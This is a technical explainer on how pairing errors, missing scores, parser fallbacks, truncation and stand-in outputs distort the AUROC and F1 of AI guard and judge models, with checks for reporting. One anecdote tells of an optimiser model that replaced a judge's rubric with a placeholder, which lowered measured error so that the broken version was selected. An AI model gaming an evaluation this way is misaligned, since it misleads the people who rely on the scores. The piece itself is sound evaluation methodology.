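For F1, it helps to write the denominator as the number of positive rows plus the number of flags, since 2TP + FP + FN counts exactly those. Shuffling the scores changes neither total. If q is the share of rows that the detector flags, a shuffle of n rows puts on average npq flags on positive rows, so

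expected F1 (random pairing) = 2pq / (p + q)

When 90% of the rows are positive and the detector flags a random 90% of all rows, F1 is 0.90. Flagging every row would score 0.947, so a reader who knows that baseline would see that something is wrong, but 0.90 looks excellent without it. In Oblakov and colleagues' 156 Russian dialogues, 85 replies are harmful and the guard flagged 106. Shuffling those flags would still give an average F1 of 0.605, compared with the real 0.691.

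If only a share m of the scores is misplaced, F1 moves that share of the way from its true value to the random one. On the 90% positive set, misplacing 30% of the scores would lower a detector's F1 only from 0.95 to about 0.935. The loss is much larger when positives are rare. With p and q both at 0.05, misplacing 30% of the scores lowers F1 from 0.80 to about 0.575.

### Scores that run the wrong way

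Scores can also be on the right rows but in the wrong direction. Some detectors return the probability that a response is safe or truthful, and a judge model may use 10 for the best response rather than the worst. If the code treats these numbers as risk scores, every correctly ordered pair becomes incorrectly ordered and an AUROC of A becomes 1 − A, which would be 0.083 for the ten-row guard.

Confusion over direction occurs in practice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audits eight cybersecurity benchmarks for language models and lists "metric-direction mismatch" among 15 recurring faults. The mismatch changed the rank of all ten models tested, by a median of one place and at most five.

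An AUROC far below 0.5 on a large test set is a good reason to check the direction of the scores. The developer should settle the direction from the detector's documentation or from separate labelled rows, not by picking whichever direction gives the higher AUROC on the test labels. Picking that way turns every result below 0.5 into one above it, so a useless detector looks slightly useful. A detector with random scores would average 0.66 instead of 0.5 on ten rows with four positives, and about 0.55 on 50 positives and 50 negatives. Someone who compares many detectors this way and reports the best one will exaggerate its performance further.

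*Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (Kamat, 2026) provides a real example where reversing the scores would have misled readers. The study fitted a model to predict the recorded outcomes of new cryptocurrency tokens. AUROC was 0.859 on the data used for fitting and 0.464 on the following two weeks, with a 95% interval from 0.411 to 0.520. Reversing the scores would have changed 0.464 to 0.536, which looks like a weak signal. But the interval includes 0.5, which suggests that the model had stopped working.

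Kamat also checked that negating the scores turned AUROC into one minus its value. This tests the arithmetic but, as Kamat notes, can't show that the scores had the right direction to begin with. An earlier version of the study reversed the probabilities by subtracting them from 1, and the check was off by 0.03. Kamat attributes the gap to lost precision. A computer stores only so many digits, so two different probabilities very close to zero can both become 1 after subtraction, which creates ties. Negating the scores avoids this.

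### Identifiers, hashes and planted rows

The basic safeguard is to give each response an identifier when the chatbot produces it and keep that identifier through labelling and scoring. Before computing anything, the code should confirm that the identifiers it got back match the ones it sent, with no blanks or repeats, and that the join didn't change the number of rows. The evaluation code in the open-source nicetoolbox aligns predictions with labels before computing AUROC and stops if it finds no matching pairs, but this wouldn't catch a join in which only some of the pairs are wrong.

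Identifiers don't show whether someone has regenerated the text, but hashes do. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The annotation tool stores the hash of the response that the annotator read, and the scoring code stores the hash of the response that the guard received. If the two differ, the row isn't aligned. Each program must compute its own hash at the time of labelling or scoring, because hashes that a later script computes from the merged table will always agree.

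Small changes such as a stripped space also change the hash, so someone has to check whether each mismatch matters. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64 characters, the maximum Anthropic allows for a custom_id, but it can't replace the identifier because identifiers in a batch must be unique and two identical refusals would have the same hash.

Kamat recorded SHA-256 hashes of the two input files before any modelling, so that later changes to the files could be detected. These hashes wouldn't reveal whether a script had read both files correctly but matched their rows incorrectly.

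The company can test the join with planted rows, which are responses whose guard scores it already knows. It scatters them irregularly through the file, checks after the join that each has the expected score and label, and removes them before computing the metrics. A few are enough to reveal a shift of the whole file or a reversed score, but finding a small share of misplaced scores takes more. If each planted row has a probability m of receiving a wrong and recognisably different score, k of them reveal the fault with probability 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. For m = 0.30, nine planted rows give a 96% chance. For m = 0.05, twenty give only a 64% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.

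Rerunning the guard on a random sample of the joined rows works equally well, provided the guard gives the same score each time. The company can only do this if it kept the exact text the guard scored. Berriche and colleagues log the prompts, raw outputs and extracted predictions for their audit, which would also let others reconstruct the pairing.

### What a permutation test can show

A permutation test shuffles the scores many times, recomputes the metric after each shuffle, and counts how often it is at least as high as the observed value. For the ten-row table, there are 210 equally likely ways to distribute the scores between four positive and six negative rows. Four of them give an AUROC of 0.917 or more, so the p-value is 4/210, or 0.019. The scores and labels are probably related, so the whole file is unlikely to be in random order.

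The permutation test is poor at detecting partial mispairing, because scores can still be related to the labels when some of them are on the wrong rows. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, shuffled AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04. If a guard has a true AUROC of 0.90 and 30% of its scores are misplaced, its expected AUROC is 0.78, nearly seven standard deviations above the chance level of 0.5. With 80% misplaced, the expected AUROC is 0.58, still about two standard deviations above chance, so the p-value can be small even when most of the scores are on the wrong rows.

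A large p-value is also ambiguous, because mispairing, a useless guard or too few rows can each produce one. The shifted table is not especially unusual, since 12 of the 210 arrangements (5.7%) give an AUROC of 0.167 or less. Repeated rows make p-values too small, because the test treats copies as independent evidence.

When the chatbot has answered each prompt several times, shuffling scores only among responses to the same prompt is more informative. This preserves any information the scores carry about the prompt. In the three-prompt example, the perfect guard's AUROC is 1.0 with correct pairing and averages 0.72 after these shuffles, the same value as the faulty join by prompt. If the observed AUROC is no higher than the shuffled ones, either the guard isn't using the responses or the code has mismatched scores and responses within each prompt. The stored hashes can help determine which.

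## What happens when scores, labels or responses are missing?

Some rows may have no score, even when every available score is matched to the right row. A guard can time out, or a judge model may write prose where the evaluation code expects a number. The second case is a parse failure, meaning that the code can't read a score or verdict from the detector's output. In either case, the code has to drop the row or fill in a value.

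Suppose the guard in the ten-row example returns no score for r6 and r9, which are both harmful and would have scored 0.35 and 0.67.

| What the code does | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing (for comparison) | 0.917 | 0.75 |
| Drops both rows | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Fills both scores with 0 | 0.50 | 0.571 |
| Fills both scores with 1 | 1.0 | 0.889 |
| Fills with 0.5 and flags scores at or above 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
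| Fills with 0.5 and flags only scores above 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.571 |

Dropping the rows improves both metrics because r6 was the guard's only miss. It also changes the test set, leaving only two positives among eight rows, so flagging every row gives an F1 of 0.40 instead of 0.571. Filling in 0.5 gives the true AUROC only by luck, because r6 then outscores one negative too many, r9 outscores one too few, and the two errors cancel.

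The right way to count missing scores in F1 depends on what the chatbot does when the guard fails to score a response. If the chatbot withholds the response, the failure has the same effect as a flag, and the correct F1 for the whole system is 0.889. If it sends the response anyway, the correct F1 is 0.571. The choice is harder for AUROC because AUROC is supposed to measure how well the guard ranks responses, and the guard didn't rank these two.

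### How far missing scores can move the metrics

Without the missing scores, the company can still calculate a range that must contain the full AUROC. Let u be the share of positive rows without a score, v the share of negative rows without one, and A the AUROC on the rows that have scores.

1. A random pair of one positive and one negative row has both scores with probability (1 − u)(1 − v). The positive scores higher in a share A of these pairs.
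2. The remaining pairs, a share of 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v), lack at least one score. At worst they are all in the wrong order, because the missing positives would have scored below everything else and the missing negatives above. At best they are all in the right order.

The limits are therefore

lowest AUROC = (1 − u)(1 − v)A

highest AUROC = (1 − u)(1 − v)A + 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

In the example, u is 0.5, v is 0 and A is 1, so the range is 0.5 to 1. Filling the missing scores with 0 gives 0.5, and filling them with 1 gives 1. When both classes have missing scores, no single fill value can reach either limit, because the lower limit requires low scores for the missing positives and high scores for the missing negatives, and the upper limit requires the reverse.

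F1 has a similar range. Suppose m₁ positive and m₀ negative rows have no score. Counting them all as errors gives the lowest value, and counting them all as correct gives the highest:

lowest F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + m₁ + m₀)

highest F1 = 2(TP + m₁) / (2(TP + m₁) + FP + FN)

For the two missing scores, these give 4/7 and 8/9, the values of 0.571 and 0.889 in the table.

The next table shows the AUROC limits for a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on the rows it scored.

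| Scores missing in each class | Lowest full AUROC | Highest full AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.882 | 0.902 |
| 5% | 0.812 | 0.910 |
| 10% | 0.729 | 0.919 |
| 20% | 0.576 | 0.936 |

Most of the range is below 0.90, since a high AUROC has little room to rise. The range is also wider than it would be for accuracy, the share of rows classified correctly, because one missing score leaves the order of every pair that contains it unknown. With 10% of the scores missing, the range is 0.19 wide for AUROC and 0.10 wide for accuracy, whose range is as wide as the share of missing rows. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026), in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*, credit Rao and Callison-Burch with applying such bounds to the accuracy of judge models.

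A few failures can greatly widen the range for AUROC if one class is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the guard fails on ten responses, so its coverage is 99%. If all ten are harmful, u is 0.5 and the range for AUROC is 0.5 wide. Any minimum coverage, such as 90%, should therefore apply to each class separately.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the response

The worst case occurs only if every missing score is as unfavorable to the detector as possible, which is unlikely. If a server drops requests at random, the remaining rows are a random sample, so excluding the rows with missing scores leaves the expected AUROC unchanged and only makes the estimate less precise.

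For F1, scores must also go missing at the same rate among positives and negatives, because F1 depends on the base rate. If the guard loses the scores for a random half of the positives but none of the negatives, AUROC still doesn't change on average, but the number of negatives per positive doubles. With the example guard's recall of 0.75 and false positive rate of 1/6, F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.667.

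Filling does more damage than dropping here. Suppose a random share m of the scores is missing in each class and the code replaces them all with 0, below every real score. A filled negative loses to every scored positive, which is correct. A filled positive loses to every scored negative, which is wrong. These two kinds of pair are equally common, and two filled rows tie, so all the pairs that contain a filled score average ½:

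expected AUROC = ½ + (1 − m)²(A − ½)

If a detector's AUROC is 0.90 on the full set of scores and 10% of them go missing at random, filling the gaps with all 0s or all 1s gives an expected AUROC of 0.824. A fill value in the middle of the scores lowers the AUROC less. If 80% of the positives and 15% of the negatives score above it, the expected AUROC is 0.88.

This would favour dropping the items with missing data, but only if the failures are random. Researchers rarely know in advance whether they are, and several evaluations have filled in missing data in ways that changed the result.

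### A broken judge that won

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system for improving a judge model. The judge rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. In an early prototype, the second model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no ratings. The evaluation code caught the parsing errors and gave every item a 3.

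On average, the reference ratings were closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's 4s and 5s. The mean absolute error therefore fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken instructions as the best version.

This result concerns error on a rating scale. The fault would have been visible in AUROC, which is exactly 0.5 when identical scores tie every pair, but it might not have been visible in F1. If a rating of 3 or lower counted as a problem, the broken judge would flag everything, and its F1 would be 0.82 on a set where 70% of the items are problems.

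### A default answer worth 66 points

Cao and colleagues audited FLARE, a collection of financial tests for language models. In one test, the model classifies 200 applicants as good or bad credit risks. None of the 200 outputs from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, contained either answer. FLARE's code for this test then looks for synonyms and, if it finds none, records the answer as "good". It found a synonym in one output and used the default for the other 199. Since 66% of the applicants are good risks, the reported accuracy was 0.66. It would have been 0 if the code had marked unreadable outputs as wrong.

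The code also recorded no missing answers, because it checks for them only after filling in the default. Another model went from 0.015 to 0.675, with 187 answers filled in by default. On a similar test with Australian applicants, where "good" is the less common answer, two models that gave no readable answers went from 0 to 0.432.

These figures are all accuracies, but the same default would be at least as misleading for F1. If a guard's code defaulted to "harmful" on a test set where 66% of the responses are harmful, the guard would have an F1 of 0.80 even if none of its output were readable.

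In FLARE's test on news headlines, the code counts an output as "Yes" only if it contains nothing else, and counts every other output as "No". A model that never gives that exact answer gets an average F1 of 0.5995, and nine of the 34 published results are exactly 0.5995. Cao and colleagues reran five of those nine models, and none produced an exact "Yes". One typical output was "Yes", some blank lines and "Yes" again, which the code counted as "No".

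A parser can also find an answer that the model never gave. FLARE's usual rule goes through the list of possible answers and takes the first one that occurs anywhere in the output. A model that only repeats the question "will the price rise or fall" is therefore recorded as predicting a rise. If a guard's possible answers were listed as "safe" and then "unsafe", this rule would read every "unsafe" as "safe", because "unsafe" contains "safe". Every score would be 0 and AUROC would be 0.5, even though the code would report no parse failures.

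### Identical outputs, different fallback rules

The fallback rule can change a comparison between models even if nobody reruns them. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026), the researchers took the scoring code of eight benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. They found five different ways of handling an unreadable answer:

| Fallback rule | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
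| Choose the option whose spelling is closest to the output | 3 |
| Choose an option at random | 2 |
| Record "yes" | 1 |
| Ask a language model to extract the answer, then choose the closest option | 1 |
| Mark the answer wrong | 1 |

One of the benchmarks asks whether an industrial part is defective. When a model replied "The object is a nail", the code turned this into "Yes" because that option was closer in spelling. Hasan and Lwowski compared this closest-option rule with marking unreadable answers wrong on all 1,670 items of the benchmark. Pixtral-12B's accuracy was 0.656 with the closest-option rule and 0.444 when unreadable answers were marked wrong. Llama-3.2-11B's was 0.741 and 0.522. The choice of rule made no difference for three other models, which answered with a clean letter.

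The strict rule, which marks unreadable answers wrong, can also be unfair. Human annotators checked 110 unreadable answers from the two models and found that 17% stated the correct answer in words, such as "No.", but the strict rule marked them wrong. A better parser would recover these answers, but not those in which the model never chose an option. The model had chosen an option in 23% of the 110 answers, usually in words, yet the closest-option rule marked 72% correct.

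These figures are also accuracies. F1 could change by a similar amount for a detector with a similar failure rate. The effect on AUROC would depend on where the fallback score ranks among the real scores.

### Guards graded only on the rows they answered

Researchers often drop failures when they compare detectors. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, removes answers for which its judge returned anything except "correct" or "incorrect" before it computes accuracy. Oblakov and colleagues followed the same rule when they compared their guard with 34 others, but they also published how many rows they dropped for each guard.

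Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on 44 datasets, 1,540 combinations in all. One combination has no result, and 81 others are missing some rows, at worst 421 of 1,709 (24.6%). Oblakov and colleagues point out that dropping failures instead of counting them as errors can raise F1 but can't lower it. This follows from the F1 formula, since each additional error increases only the denominator.

Missing verdicts can change the ranking of guards with similar scores. On the English benchmark Aegis-2.0, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 had an F1 of 0.86 on responses but gave no usable verdict for 36 of the 852. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had an F1 of 0.84 and gave a usable verdict for every response. If about half of the responses are harmful and the Nemotron guard flags about half, counting its 36 failures as errors would lower its F1 to roughly 0.82, below Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's.

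Medical researchers sometimes count failures as errors, an approach called "intention to diagnose". They count an unreadable scan as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Treating a guard's failed rows the same way gives the lower limit of its F1. This limit is a useful check, but it shouldn't replace the guard's ordinary F1, because no real guard would get every failed row wrong.

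### A case in which the rule made no difference

Missing scores don't always matter. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judge models for the probability that an answer was correct, to test whether a correction that makes these probabilities more accurate on one kind of task also helps on another. If the judge's output contained no number, the code recorded 0.5.

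Gemma-2 failed to give a number for 20.6% of the 320 items and Phi-3 for 14.1%, while the other six judges in the main experiment failed on almost none. Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis without the failed rows. The average changes in the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, differed by at most 0.008 from the original analysis. The most reliable correction made results worse in 9.4% of cases, as before, and no conclusion changed.

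The result is reassuring for that study, but it doesn't show that 0.5 is a safe default. Only 4.4% of the scores were missing across all eight judges, and the conclusions are averages over 448 transfers between tasks. The study also didn't test how the choice affected AUROC. A company evaluating only the Gemma-2 judge would have a fifth of its scores missing, so the limits on its AUROC would be far apart.

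Afrin and Shihab also found no simple way to prevent the failures. When they forced the judges to output only digits, Gemma-2's failures on a second set of answers fell from 46 to 0, but Zephyr's rose from 0 to 112. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the overall failure rate ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%.

### Harder responses fail more often

Missing scores are most misleading when they are concentrated on responses the detector would have got wrong. Suppose a fifth of the responses in each class are borderline. Given one response from each class, a judge ranks the pair correctly 98% of the time if neither is borderline, and 70% of the time otherwise. Its AUROC over all rows is 0.88. If it hedges on every borderline response instead of giving a score, and the code drops those rows, its AUROC rises to 0.98.

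Some models' replies can be much harder to parse than others'. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a judge that has said "no" many times in a conversation becomes more likely to say it again. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals. The parser couldn't read 7.09% of more than 84,000 replies, but the rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two models with the most failures tended to give long conditional answers beginning with phrases such as "This depends on".

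The failure rate also differed between the conditions being compared, from 9.71% when the item came first in a conversation to 6.29% after a series of mostly negative verdicts. Temkit tested how much this mattered by filling every gap in the least and then the most favourable way, the same reasoning that gives the limits on AUROC. The estimated effect was −0.17 standard deviations with the failures dropped, and between −0.025 and −0.32 with them filled. The effect therefore stayed negative, but its size is uncertain.

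*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) let judges answer that a criterion didn't apply or that they couldn't assess it, and excluded those answers when calculating accuracy. On one set of dialogues, accuracy is based on 202 to 225 items, depending on the judge. Nearly all of the language models' abstentions on that set concern a single criterion, error recovery, so the remaining items include fewer about error recovery.

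How often a judge declines can also depend on the target model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has judges decide only when they can keep the risk of error below a chosen level. At a level of 0.20, the larger judges decided more than 80% of the cases on two difficult question sets when Qwen-8B wrote the answers, while a small judge decided fewer than 15%. When the stronger Llama-70B wrote the answers, even the best judge decided only 53% of the cases on one of these sets. Computing AUROC on only the decided cases would compare the two target models on different subsets of the questions.

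When detectors are missing scores for different rows, recomputing their AUROCs on the rows that all of them scored makes the comparison fairer. The result applies only to those rows, which may be easier than the rest. The company can check for this by comparing failure rates between the two classes and across topics and response lengths, and by having someone read a sample of the rows where scoring failed.

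### Scores that are missing but not unknown

Replacing a missing score with a fill value sometimes discards information about that score. A judge's risk score is often the probability it gives to the word "unsafe". *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of closed models reveal, at most, log-probabilities for a handful of the most likely tokens. If "unsafe" isn't among them, the score is missing.

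If "unsafe" is not on the list, the company still knows that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. If the judge gave "safe" a probability of 0.98 and the lowest listed token has 0.0001, the risk score is at most 0.0001. Filling it with 0.5 would turn one of the judge's most confident verdicts into an uncertain one. Using 0 would be nearly right, but several such rows would tie. If neither "safe" nor "unsafe" is on the list, the judge has probably started to write something else, and the row is a real failure. Chlenski and colleagues expect many more missing values in open-ended tasks than in classification, where the likely answers are few and predictable.

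### Labels only for flagged responses

Labels can be missing too, usually for a reason. Once a guard is running, the company's reviewers may read only the responses that it flags. In the ten-row example with a threshold of 0.5, they would label r1, r4, r7 and r9. On those four rows, AUROC is 1.0 and F1 is 0.857. These values leave out r6, a harmful response that the guard let through and nobody has read. Treating the six unread responses as harmless gives the same two values. Either way, no response that the guard let through is counted as harmful, so recall is always 1.

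Medical researchers call this verification bias, or partial verification bias. Patients who test positive on a screening test usually have the biopsy or other procedure that settles the diagnosis, while most who test negative don't. A study that includes only patients with a settled diagnosis tends to overestimate the test's sensitivity (recall). It also tends to overestimate the false positive rate, because it leaves out many healthy patients who correctly tested negative.

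The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged responses too. Suppose the guard flags 500 of 10,000 responses. Reviewers read all 500 and find 300 harmful ones. They also read a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged responses and find five harmful ones.

| | Labelled rows only | Weighted to all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses missed | 5 | 95 |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| False positive rate | 0.29 | 0.02 |
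| F1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The second column counts each reviewed, unflagged response 19 times, because reviewers read only 500 of the 9,500 unflagged responses. Medical researchers call this the Begg–Greenes correction. It uses the same kind of weighting as for the human-checked subsample of a judge's labels, and these weights also give a corrected AUROC. Precision needs no correction because reviewers read every flagged response.

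The corrected recall is uncertain because it is based on only five harmful responses out of 500. That is a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%, so the guard may have missed anywhere from 41 to 220 harmful responses, and its recall could be between 0.58 and 0.88. Reading more of the unflagged responses narrows that interval. Choosing more of them from just below the threshold also helps, as long as the weights account for this.

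The correction also assumes that the choice of responses to review depended only on things the company recorded, such as the score. If reviewers read unflagged responses that users had complained about, they would find far more harm than in a random sample. Weighting those responses as if they were a random sample would underestimate recall.

### Empty responses and API errors

The response itself can be missing. Suppose ten more calls to the chatbot fail and return empty text. An annotator labels each one harmless, and the guard gives each a score of 0. The table now has 16 negative rows instead of six, and every harmful response scores higher than all ten new ones. The guard therefore ranks 62 of 64 pairs correctly, and AUROC rises from 0.917 to 0.969. F1 stays at 0.75 because the empty rows are all true negatives.

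In general, adding k empty rows that score below every positive changes an AUROC of A to (N × A + k)/(N + k), where N is the original number of negatives. With enough failed calls, any guard would have an AUROC close to 1. In the example, the base rate also falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers the F1 for flagging everything from 0.571 to 0.333. An unchanged F1 of 0.75 then looks like a larger improvement over that baseline.

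If the guard also fails on empty text and the code fills in the missing scores with 0.5, AUROC falls instead, to 0.813, and with an inclusive threshold F1 falls to 0.333. Neither change reflects how well the guard recognises harmful responses.

An error message stored in place of a response causes the same problem, and it may replace harmful responses in particular, because some providers block output that their filters flag as dangerous. If the provider blocks r6 and an annotator labels the error message harmless, the guard's only miss becomes a true negative. If the message gets a score of 0, AUROC becomes 1.0 and F1 becomes 0.857.

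A failed call has no response from the target model, so it doesn't produce an aligned row. The company should repeat the call and, if it fails again, leave the row out of both metrics but keep it in the count of intended rows. The API's status for each call helps distinguish a failed call from a successful call that returned an empty response.

### Truncated text

A truncated response is harder to spot because it contains real text from the target model. If the test stops each reply after 200 tokens but the product allows 2,000, a reply that turns harmful in its second half will look harmless in the test. The label and score may be right for the shorter text, but users would receive the longer one. If the product has the same limit, users see the truncated reply too, so it belongs in the test.

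DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, encountered incomplete responses when choosing between two models to coach dental hygiene students. Granite-4.1-8B did better in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and quality measure. But some of the other model's replies were cut off, and they say the preference for Granite depends partly on those replies. Their procedure therefore compares the models with and without the truncated replies. It also checks each judge's scores for missing values, values outside the scale, duplicated columns and constants before anyone uses them.

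Truncation isn't always the main cause of missing answers. In the financial tests that Cao and colleagues audited, only 9.1% of the outputs without a readable answer had stopped in the middle of the model's reasoning. When Hasan and Lwowski quadrupled the token limit for their two least compliant models, the share of unreadable answers fell only from 29% to 27% for one and from 37% to 33% for the other.

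The detector's input can also be cut, leaving the row with a score that describes only part of the response. The judges in Afrin and Shihab's study received only the first 300 characters of each answer, so they couldn't have detected later mistakes. In the guard that Oblakov and colleagues built, the text to be judged is at the end of the prompt, so the usual way of shortening a long input, cutting from the end, would remove that text entirely. Cutting from the beginning would remove the policy that tells the guard what counts as harmful, and in both cases the guard would still return a verdict.

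### Simulated outputs left over from testing

Developers often write a stand-in for the chatbot or the guard to test the rest of the program without paying for API calls. It might return a fixed sentence in place of each response, or a made-up score. If the program switches to the stand-in automatically when an API key is missing or a call fails, simulated rows can end up in the final results.

The effect of a stand-in depends on how it was written. A fixed harmless sentence with a low score works like an empty response and raises AUROC. Random scores pull AUROC towards 0.5. The most dangerous stand-in takes its scores from the labels, for instance 0.9 for harmful rows and 0.1 for harmless ones. Developers use it to check the charts, but it gives an AUROC and F1 of exactly 1.

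AUROC and F1 should not include any simulated rows. The program should record whether each row's response and score came from real calls, and stop if a simulated response or score reaches the calculation. It is best if evaluation code never switches to simulated output automatically.

### What the metric libraries do with gaps

Common software libraries prevent only some of these mistakes. The AUROC function in scikit-learn stops with an error if any score is "not a number", the usual code for a missing value. F1 is less protected because developers normally apply the threshold before calling the library. In Python, comparing "not a number" with 0.5 gives false, so a missing score becomes a decision not to flag. With r6 and r9 missing, this produces an F1 of 0.571 and no warning.

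TorchMetrics, a library of metrics for PyTorch, has a setting that ignores rows with a chosen label value, such as −1 for a response that nobody has labelled. The setting doesn't handle missing scores. TorchMetrics flags only scores above the threshold, so a missing score filled in as 0.5 counts as unflagged at a threshold of 0.5. A developer who writes the comparison by hand may well use ≥ instead, which flags that row and gives the other F1 in the first table.

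The libraries also differ when one class is absent and AUROC is undefined. Recent versions of scikit-learn give a warning and return "not a number", while older ones stopped with an error. TorchMetrics gives a warning and returns 0, the same score a detector would get for ranking every pair backwards. Suppose the company computes AUROC separately for ten kinds of harm, gets 0.90 for nine of them and has no harmful examples of the tenth. Counting the tenth as 0 lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.81.

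## What should be checked and reported before giving an AUROC or F1?

A metric library checks the format of the labels and scores but not where they came from, so the company has to decide whether its table justifies an AUROC and an F1. It should run the following checks in order, because no later calculation can correct for simulated responses, labels that belong to other text, or mismatched rows.

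| Check | Passes if | If it fails, report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Real responses | The target model generated every response under the tested conditions | Nothing about the target model; results on other text only with its writer named |
| 2. Labels | A person or program judged each of these responses, and a human-checked sample supports the labels | How many responses the detector flagged |
| 3. Matching | Each score belongs to exactly one labelled response with identical text | The number of positive labels and the number of flags, separately |
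| 4. Coverage | Nearly all rows in each class have a usable score | Counts that include the unscored rows, and the lowest and highest possible metrics |
| 5. Class sizes | Both classes are present, with enough rows for a useful interval | Recall if all rows are positive, the false positive rate if all are negative, counts if one class is tiny |
| 6. Direction and threshold | The company fixed both without using the test labels | AUROC alone if only the threshold is in doubt, neither metric if the direction is |

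If the table passes every check, both metrics can be computed, unless the detector returns only verdicts. Such a detector gets an F1 but no AUROC, because it has no graded scores to rank. If the table fails a check, the metrics that depend on that check should not be computed, and the substitute in the last column should be used instead.

### When only one class or only verdicts exist

When every row is positive, precision is 1 and F1 depends only on the recall R:

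F1 (all rows positive) = 2R / (1 + R)

In the 156 Russian dialogues that Oblakov and colleagues set aside for their final test, the guard flagged 66 of the 85 harmful replies, which gives a recall of 0.776 and an F1 of 0.874 on those replies. The F1 is higher but adds no information beyond the recall. Oblakov and colleagues mark the false positive rate for these replies as "n/a", which is safer than a 0 because someone might later average the 0 with real values.

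If a detector gives only verdicts, its ROC curve has one point between its two corners. The area under the curve is the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate, which gives the 0.792 for the ten-row table. Reporting the two rates separately gives readers more information, and they won't mistake the rates for an AUROC computed from graded scores.

### Naming the positive class

Some detectors predict success instead of failure. In *Peeking Inside LLMs* (Santra, Datta and Ghosh, 2026), small classifiers use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer about a legal case is right, and label 1 means "correct". Reversing both the scores and the labels leaves AUROC unchanged, but F1 then describes the other class, so a correct AUROC doesn't show that F1 refers to the intended class. For example, if harmless responses count as positive in the ten-row table,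 there are five true positives, one false positive and one false negative. F1 is then 0.833 instead of 0.75, while AUROC is still 0.917.

A report should also say which F1 it gives. On one set of 945 Russian replies, a single run of the guard by Oblakov and colleagues has an F1 of 0.671 for the harmful class and a macro-F1 (the average over both classes) of 0.821. Loose naming of metrics can spread, as *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) shows. It describes a well-known 2018 challenge that called TP/(TP + FP + FN) "precision" within its main metric, a name that later papers adopted. The example guard's precision would be 0.60 instead of 0.75 under that formula.

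### Choosing a threshold before the test

The company can choose a threshold by comparing how bad the two kinds of error are. If a missed harmful response is k times as bad as a needless interruption, flagging is worthwhile when the probability that the response is harmful is at least 1/(1 + k). *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%.

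With k = 4, the guard's threshold would be 0.2. In the ten-row table, it would then catch all four harmful responses and raise four false alarms, so F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.667. But the total weighted error would fall from 5 (one miss weighted 4 and one false alarm weighted 1) to 4. The threshold with the highest F1 doesn't always have the lowest weighted error. In this table, a threshold of 0.6 gives the highest F1, 0.857, with a weighted error of 4, while a threshold of 0.35 gives an F1 of 0.80 with a weighted error of 2.

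This method needs calibrated probabilities, which a detector may not have. Guo and colleagues found that the probabilities from Jev, the commercial detector they tested, were close to calibrated across the pooled benchmarks. Within individual benchmarks, however, the average probability differed from the base rate by a median of 0.125. On a benchmark of attempts to talk a model into granting access, Jev's AUROC was 0.953, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.095 because its scores almost never reached 0.5. When they chose the threshold on half the items and applied it to the other half, F1 was 0.928.

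Across 31 benchmarks, this split raised the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.822, and ten labelled items were enough to reach 0.793. On the eight benchmarks with validated labels, however, the split lowered the median from 0.721 at the default threshold to 0.694. A report should include the kind of threshold used, because users need some labelled responses of their own to fit one.

### Test labels can also enter through the score

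Guo and colleagues tried 15 to 40 ways of turning Jev's answers into a score for each benchmark. Choosing the best method and reporting its AUROC on the same items would have overstated AUROC by a median of 0.014, and by up to 0.13 on benchmarks with fewer than 50 items. They therefore chose a method using half of the items and evaluated it on the rest.

Some methods also used information that defines the label. On the prompt-injection benchmark with the faulty official label, code that compared Jev's answer with the injected task's correct answer reached an AUROC of 1.00, while the best method using Jev alone reached 0.55. Guo and colleagues excluded such combinations from Jev's results.

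To catch less obvious cases, they shuffled Jev's answers among the items, left the other inputs in place and recomputed the final scores. AUROC should then be about 0.5. For one method on a multiple-choice benchmark, it stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 because the code also used the target model's confidence, and the label was positive only for confident mistakes. Any company whose risk score combines a detector's output with other data should run this test.

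### The reporting rules of RLCDAlignBench

For RLCDAlignBench, Guo and colleagues set explicit rules that cover most of the remaining checks:

- A scoring method enters AUROC comparisons only if it gives a score for at least 90% of the items.
- An abstention counts as "not flagged" in F1.
- Benchmarks with fewer than five items in the smaller class don't enter any average.
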